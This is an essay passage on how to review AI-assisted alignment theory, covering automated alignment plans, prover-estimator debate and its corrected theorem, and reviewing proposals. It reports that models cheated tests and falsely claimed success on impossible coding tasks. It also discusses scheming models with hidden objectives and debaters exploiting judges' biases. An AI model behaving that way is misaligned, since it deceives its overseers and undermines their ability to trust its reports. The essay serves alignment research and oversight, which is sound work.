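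Avasthi (2026) makes a similar complaint about arXiv. She argues that the monthly limit ties how much science enters the record to how many hours volunteers can spare, when researchers with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days. She discloses that Claude organised the post from her rant and that she then argued with it and revised the draft. Boboris, who called the limit a stopgap, would presumably agree that it is crude. But putting papers online when nobody has time to look at them doesn't make them reliable, and a quota at least applies equally to a famous laboratory and an unknown student.

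LessWrong's critics could test their claim, because the moderators publish the posts they reject. Experts could grade a random sample without knowing why each post was rejected, and count how many were worth reading. Neither the critics nor the moderators have offered such a count.

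## Reviewing AI-assisted alignment theory

A leading proposal for making very powerful AI systems safe is to have AI agents do more and more of the alignment research. Developers would first confirm that today's agents aren't secretly working against them. Those agents would help people assess the next generation of agents, which would help assess the one after it. For each generation, someone would combine the research into an estimate of how likely the new system is to be *scheming*, and the developer would deploy it if the estimate was low enough.

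*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this plan and argues that it could fail even if no agent sabotages anything, because the research could contain errors that nobody notices. Parts of the plan are already under way. A nonprofit called Resolution applies "heavy automation" to theoretical and empirical alignment research, according to the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal for the field.

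### Why alignment theory is hard to referee

Researchers disagree about what the central words mean. Bowkis and colleagues count a system as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They point out that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly, for a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A model that picks up a hidden objective only after deployment, from instructions someone has slipped into its input, could be scheming in the wide sense but not the narrow one. A proof that a training method never produces schemers in the narrow sense would not cover this model, and a referee who checked only the proof wouldn't notice the gap.

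The field also has few qualified readers. Geoffrey Irving, for example, co-wrote the best-known recent theorem about AI debate, a sketch of how a developer might base a safety argument on debate, and the paper in which Bowkis and colleagues doubt whether debate is enough. He is also Resolution's chief scientist and an adviser to the Alignment Journal. None of this is improper, but a field where one person fills so many roles can't have many independent referees.

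Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the aether to show how a science can recover from a shared mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through this invisible medium, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers can't count on experiments to correct them in time, because a developer can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it does harm. They test substitutes instead, such as weaker models or models deliberately made dishonest, and then have to judge what the results imply about the real system.

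### Which research people can evaluate

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides alignment research by how people can tell good work from bad. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments or formal methods. He calls the rest *conceptual alignment research*. He proposes automating the experimental and formal work first, doing a huge amount of it, and using the results to help automate the conceptual work safely. He thinks this has "a real shot" but could fail in many ways.

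On this division, the theorems of alignment theory are checkable, while the arguments that connect them to actual AI systems are mostly conceptual. The argument about sure losses and utility functions went wrong where it connected theorems to AI systems.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress, so the two kinds of work may be harder to separate than Carlsmith suggests. Carlsmith agreed that scientists have to interpret their measurements. But he thought that experiments give them many chances to notice a bad interpretation, and that people have a better record of evaluating biology or computer science than philosophy.

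Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because some judgements are hard even in experimental work. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from *fuzzy* ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, are harmless because anyone can do them. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because a model trained on human approval will learn the same mistakes.

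Such training may also leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss, much as it taught Wen and colleagues' small models to defend wrong answers. Models will also make some mistakes that people rarely make. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human reviewer may not think to check the file name.

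The alignment researcher Abram Demski has a similar worry about AI-written alignment work that is plausible but wrong. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* starts from the concern that models' answers to hard-to-verify questions will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate.

All of this rests more on argument than on measurement. Bowkis and colleagues don't compare the error rates of human-written and AI-written alignment research, and their most striking figures come from programming. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Those failures are easy to detect because everyone knows the tasks are impossible.

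Their point about combining evidence is stronger, because it holds even if every paper is correct. Imagine ten tests, each of which would miss a scheming model one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all ten tests will miss it only once in ten billion times. If every miss has the same cause, such as a shared false assumption about how models work, all ten will miss it one time in ten. A reader of the ten papers may be unable to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

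### Is checking easier than producing?

Review can work because judging an argument doesn't always take as much skill as inventing it, and in mathematics it often takes far less. For example, anyone can check in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors by hand takes much longer.

The Alignment Journal describes a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu that takes this idea further. They rank four tasks from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing it, auditing the review, and arbitrating between an author and a reviewer who have both made their case. Since arbitration is the easiest, they suggest that authors and reviewers try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. Their evidence that models can already arbitrate comes from experiments on a rejected conference paper.

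Checking is easier than producing only when there is something specific to check. A flaw may be hard to find but quick to confirm once found, like the factors of a large number. Deciding whether a theorem matters is a different kind of task. In a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, all 22,977 submissions received an AI review. In a survey afterwards, 46.6 per cent of reviewers said that the AI had caught problems people would struggle to catch, and 49.4 per cent said that it had missed things people would catch. The AI was weakest at judging novelty and significance. A referee of alignment theory has to judge significance, because a correct theorem may have no bearing on safety.

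### A theorem about debate

In *debate*, two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a person to answer directly, and the person judges the result. In the original version, one debater splits its argument into parts and its opponent picks one to attack. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the person to check.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding one false part among many. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing the factors, so both debaters know one of the claims is false. But neither can find out which, and the honest opponent loses. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

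*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, still splits up the argument, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward if later rounds or the human judge show that she was right. In the example, Bob can say that each range has a 99 per cent chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably point to a bad estimate.

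The theorem gives two bounds on Alice's average reward. Let d be the number of times the debaters split the argument, s the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, and ρ a measure of how fragile her arguments are. Then:

- if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every part and can argue stably, her reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays;
- whatever Alice does, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her reward to s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is an error that shrinks as Bob computes more.

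With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, if she is honest, and at most about 0.0035 plus η if she is right 90 per cent of the time. She therefore earns more by being honest, as long as η is below 0.0004. The paper concludes that if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best reply, she does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

Under the paper's *stability* condition, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn this. On average at most 40ε of them are wrong, so the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most 40ε/10, or 4ε, which gives ρ = 4. If an argument instead has 60 steps that must all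 be right, the chance of failure can reach 60ε. When ε is 1 per cent, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 4 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

If Alice has only fragile arguments for a true answer, she may lose the debate, and the protocol then rejects the answer. Its inventors consider this mistake safer than accepting a false answer. Because mathematical proofs are fragile, the inventors suggest having Lean check mathematical claims and using debate for the rest.

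### The mistake in the first version

The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, the old definition of stability limited errors in *conditional* probabilities (the probability of one part given the others). The new definition limits errors in *marginal* probabilities (the probability of each part alone). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors.

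The drug example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose each of the 40 favourable studies has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more are wrong is less than one in a hundred billion. But if the studies fall into four groups of ten, and each group relies on a single laboratory whose equipment may be faulty, that chance can reach 4 per cent, even though each study is still only 1 per cent likely to be wrong. Likewise, ten tests for scheming are more likely to fail together if they share an assumption than if they are independent.

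Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the original result from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. Beth Barnes, who had first described obfuscated arguments, discussed the stability condition with Irving in the comments, but neither they nor anyone else there noticed the mistake. The paper discloses no AI help, so this is evidence about the mistakes people make when they write alignment theory. A model drafting such a definition could make the same mistake, and a referee could miss it even after checking every inference that follows the definition.

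### What else has to be true

A developer who wants to rely on debate needs a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one. Even the corrected theorem is only one premise in such a case, and the others are about actual systems.

The theorem requires that important questions have stable arguments and that Alice know the answer to every part. Brown-Cohen and Irving say it is still an open question how often people can find such arguments in practice. Barnes told them their title was "a bit misleading" because the theorem doesn't show whether obfuscation will be a problem in real debates. The July 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

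Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. Irving accepts that if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. Bob's computation must also be feasible. The theorem's limit on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. For 60 parts, that factor has 55 digits, so the debaters would have to handle the drug argument in smaller pieces over more rounds. Each extra round divides the reward for honesty by ρ again, making the reward harder to detect during training.

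Training must also lead the debaters to the behaviour that the theorem describes, and the first evidence on this is discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game, and the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the best strategies rather than how a model learns them, and other training methods may work better.

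The person who judges the final claims must not have systematic biases. The commenter Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable, since Alice could choose her subclaims to exploit this bias. Irving called this a big issue and mentioned safety research in particular, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

Finally, being right on average must be good enough. If a system answers 99.5 per cent of a million questions correctly, it still gets 5,000 wrong, and the theorem doesn't limit how much harm those can do. The theorem also covers only the answers a system gives in debates, so a developer needs a separate reason to think the system will act safely elsewhere.

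*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticizes alignment safety cases in general because researchers often use them to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. An engineer working that way would have to revisit each of these conditions whenever the model, its users or its training changed.

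### A trial in economic theory

It is unclear how much alignment theory language models have already written, partly because authors often don't have to disclose it. There is a documented trial in economic theory, which also builds mathematical models of agents and incentives. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to design an incentive scheme against grade inflation in three separate runs. In the first, Claude wrote a careful proof alone. In the second, a model from another company tried to refute Claude's proposals. In the third, several agents divided up the work, and a reviewing agent had to approve each result.

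None of the runs produced the kind of scheme Koren had asked for. The refutation attempts exposed three false claims. The reviewing agent rejected a plan to reward teachers for honest grading because the plan scored each teacher against a statistic that was independent of what that teacher knew. Such a score can't distinguish an honest teacher from one who gives everyone the same grade.

The solo proof looked the most finished and had received the least checking. The multi-agent output looked the worst because it was full of flags marking unproven steps. Koren warns that the mathematics in all three is still unverified. The trial covers one problem, one researcher and one pair of models, so it shows that these failures can happen and can be caught, but not how often.

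### Steps that reviewers could take

The easiest step is for experts to agree on the statement before anyone tries to prove it. Zhang and colleagues recommended this after Claude spent time trying to prove three false statements in learning theory. It catches false statements early and makes it harder to prove a different statement without anyone noticing. For alignment theory, it would make sense to also ask the experts what the theorem would imply about a real system if it were true. This is an inference from the debate example, and nobody has tested it. It might take a few experts an afternoon. If they can't agree because they define "scheming" differently, the paper should report the disagreement.

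Authors can also list every premise with its source. Koren proposes a ledger of everything that remains unproven, which should expose unacknowledged premises. The only evidence is that single trial, where the output with the most flags also contained the most honest account of its gaps. A ledger takes time to write and makes a paper uglier. It also can't include a premise that neither the author nor the model has noticed, so someone else should try to add to it.

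Definitions deserve a separate review. Some mathematicians already put them in a separate Lean file that the proof-writing agents can't change. A natural extension for alignment theory (again an inference) is to give the definitions to someone who hasn't read the proof and ask for cases where the definitions give the wrong answer. The debate paper is the best argument for this, since its mistake was in a definition. Such a reader might think of a case like the laboratories with faulty equipment. This review requires an additional expert, though that expert doesn't need to read the proof.

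The most demanding step is to rebuild the argument without the model. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend this alongside formal checks. Rebuilding the argument could catch false steps, hidden premises and bad definitions. They also value later work that uses a proof's method. After OpenAI announced its non-sofic group, Francesco Fournier-Facio, and separately Kun and Thom, used the same mechanism to construct new examples, which they could hardly have done without understanding it. Neither paper includes a line-by-line check of OpenAI's proof.

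A specialist may need weeks to reconstruct an argument in full. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that future alignment arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow, in which case nobody could reconstruct those arguments. Running the model twice is a poor substitute. Two of Koren's runs produced the same unexpected formula without access to each other's output, but both used Claude, so a shared error could explain the agreement.

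Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest to measure how many errors reviewers miss. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers have estimated this rate of false passes for machine-learning and psychology papers. The test needs many errors to be informative. If reviewers find 14 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. Writing convincing errors takes expert time. Planted errors may also be easier to find than those that survive a model's training, but a low detection rate would still be a clear warning that reviewers miss too much.

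Disclosing AI use takes authors a few minutes, and the Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to do it. But disclosure doesn't catch any error by itself, and the EA Forum's experience suggests that readers learn little from a general statement. If authors said which definitions, premises and steps the model had supplied, reviewers could start with those. That would probably help more, though this too is an inference.

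Corrections should stay public, including corrections to reviews. Sienicki and Sienicki follow this rule with their withdrawn objection to OpenAI's quantum proof. The footnote in the debate paper is a good model because it explains what was wrong, what changed and who found the mistake. A researcher who learned the protocol from the 2025 announcement can use the footnote to see which definition to replace. The main drawback of a public correction is embarrassment, but it stops others from building on a result that its authors have abandoned.

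### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 the Alignment Journal began inviting selected papers for review, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its advisers include Irving, Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year. Submissions should make claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The journal also welcomes counterexamples, refutations of published results, and failed attempts at formalisation if their authors can explain the failure.

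Authors must state serious caveats prominently, for instance in the abstract. The debate paper states its stability condition in the abstract, as an editor could have required under this rule. The rule may be harder to apply to philosophy. A commenter on the Alignment Journal's first announcement thought that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and that reviewers would find very speculative work especially hard to judge.

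The journal plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. It will also print a *reviewer abstract*, a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, beside the authors' own abstract. Under one possible scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if delivered a week early. An excellent one would earn $1,500 if delivered two weeks early by the reviewer who also writes the reviewer abstract. In a trial with a conference's proceedings, reviews and reviewer abstracts cost about $850 per paper, and the organisers saw very little conflict between reviewers and authors over the wording.

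The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely but holds them responsible for what they submit. It may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper, for about $30. Reviewers would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first reading.

The journal considers about $3,000 a paper reasonable to spend on reviewers. At that price, reviewing as many manuscripts as OpenAI released in October would cost about $2.2 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. It would be harder to find two or three people for each manuscript who could both follow the proof and judge whether its definitions applied to real systems.
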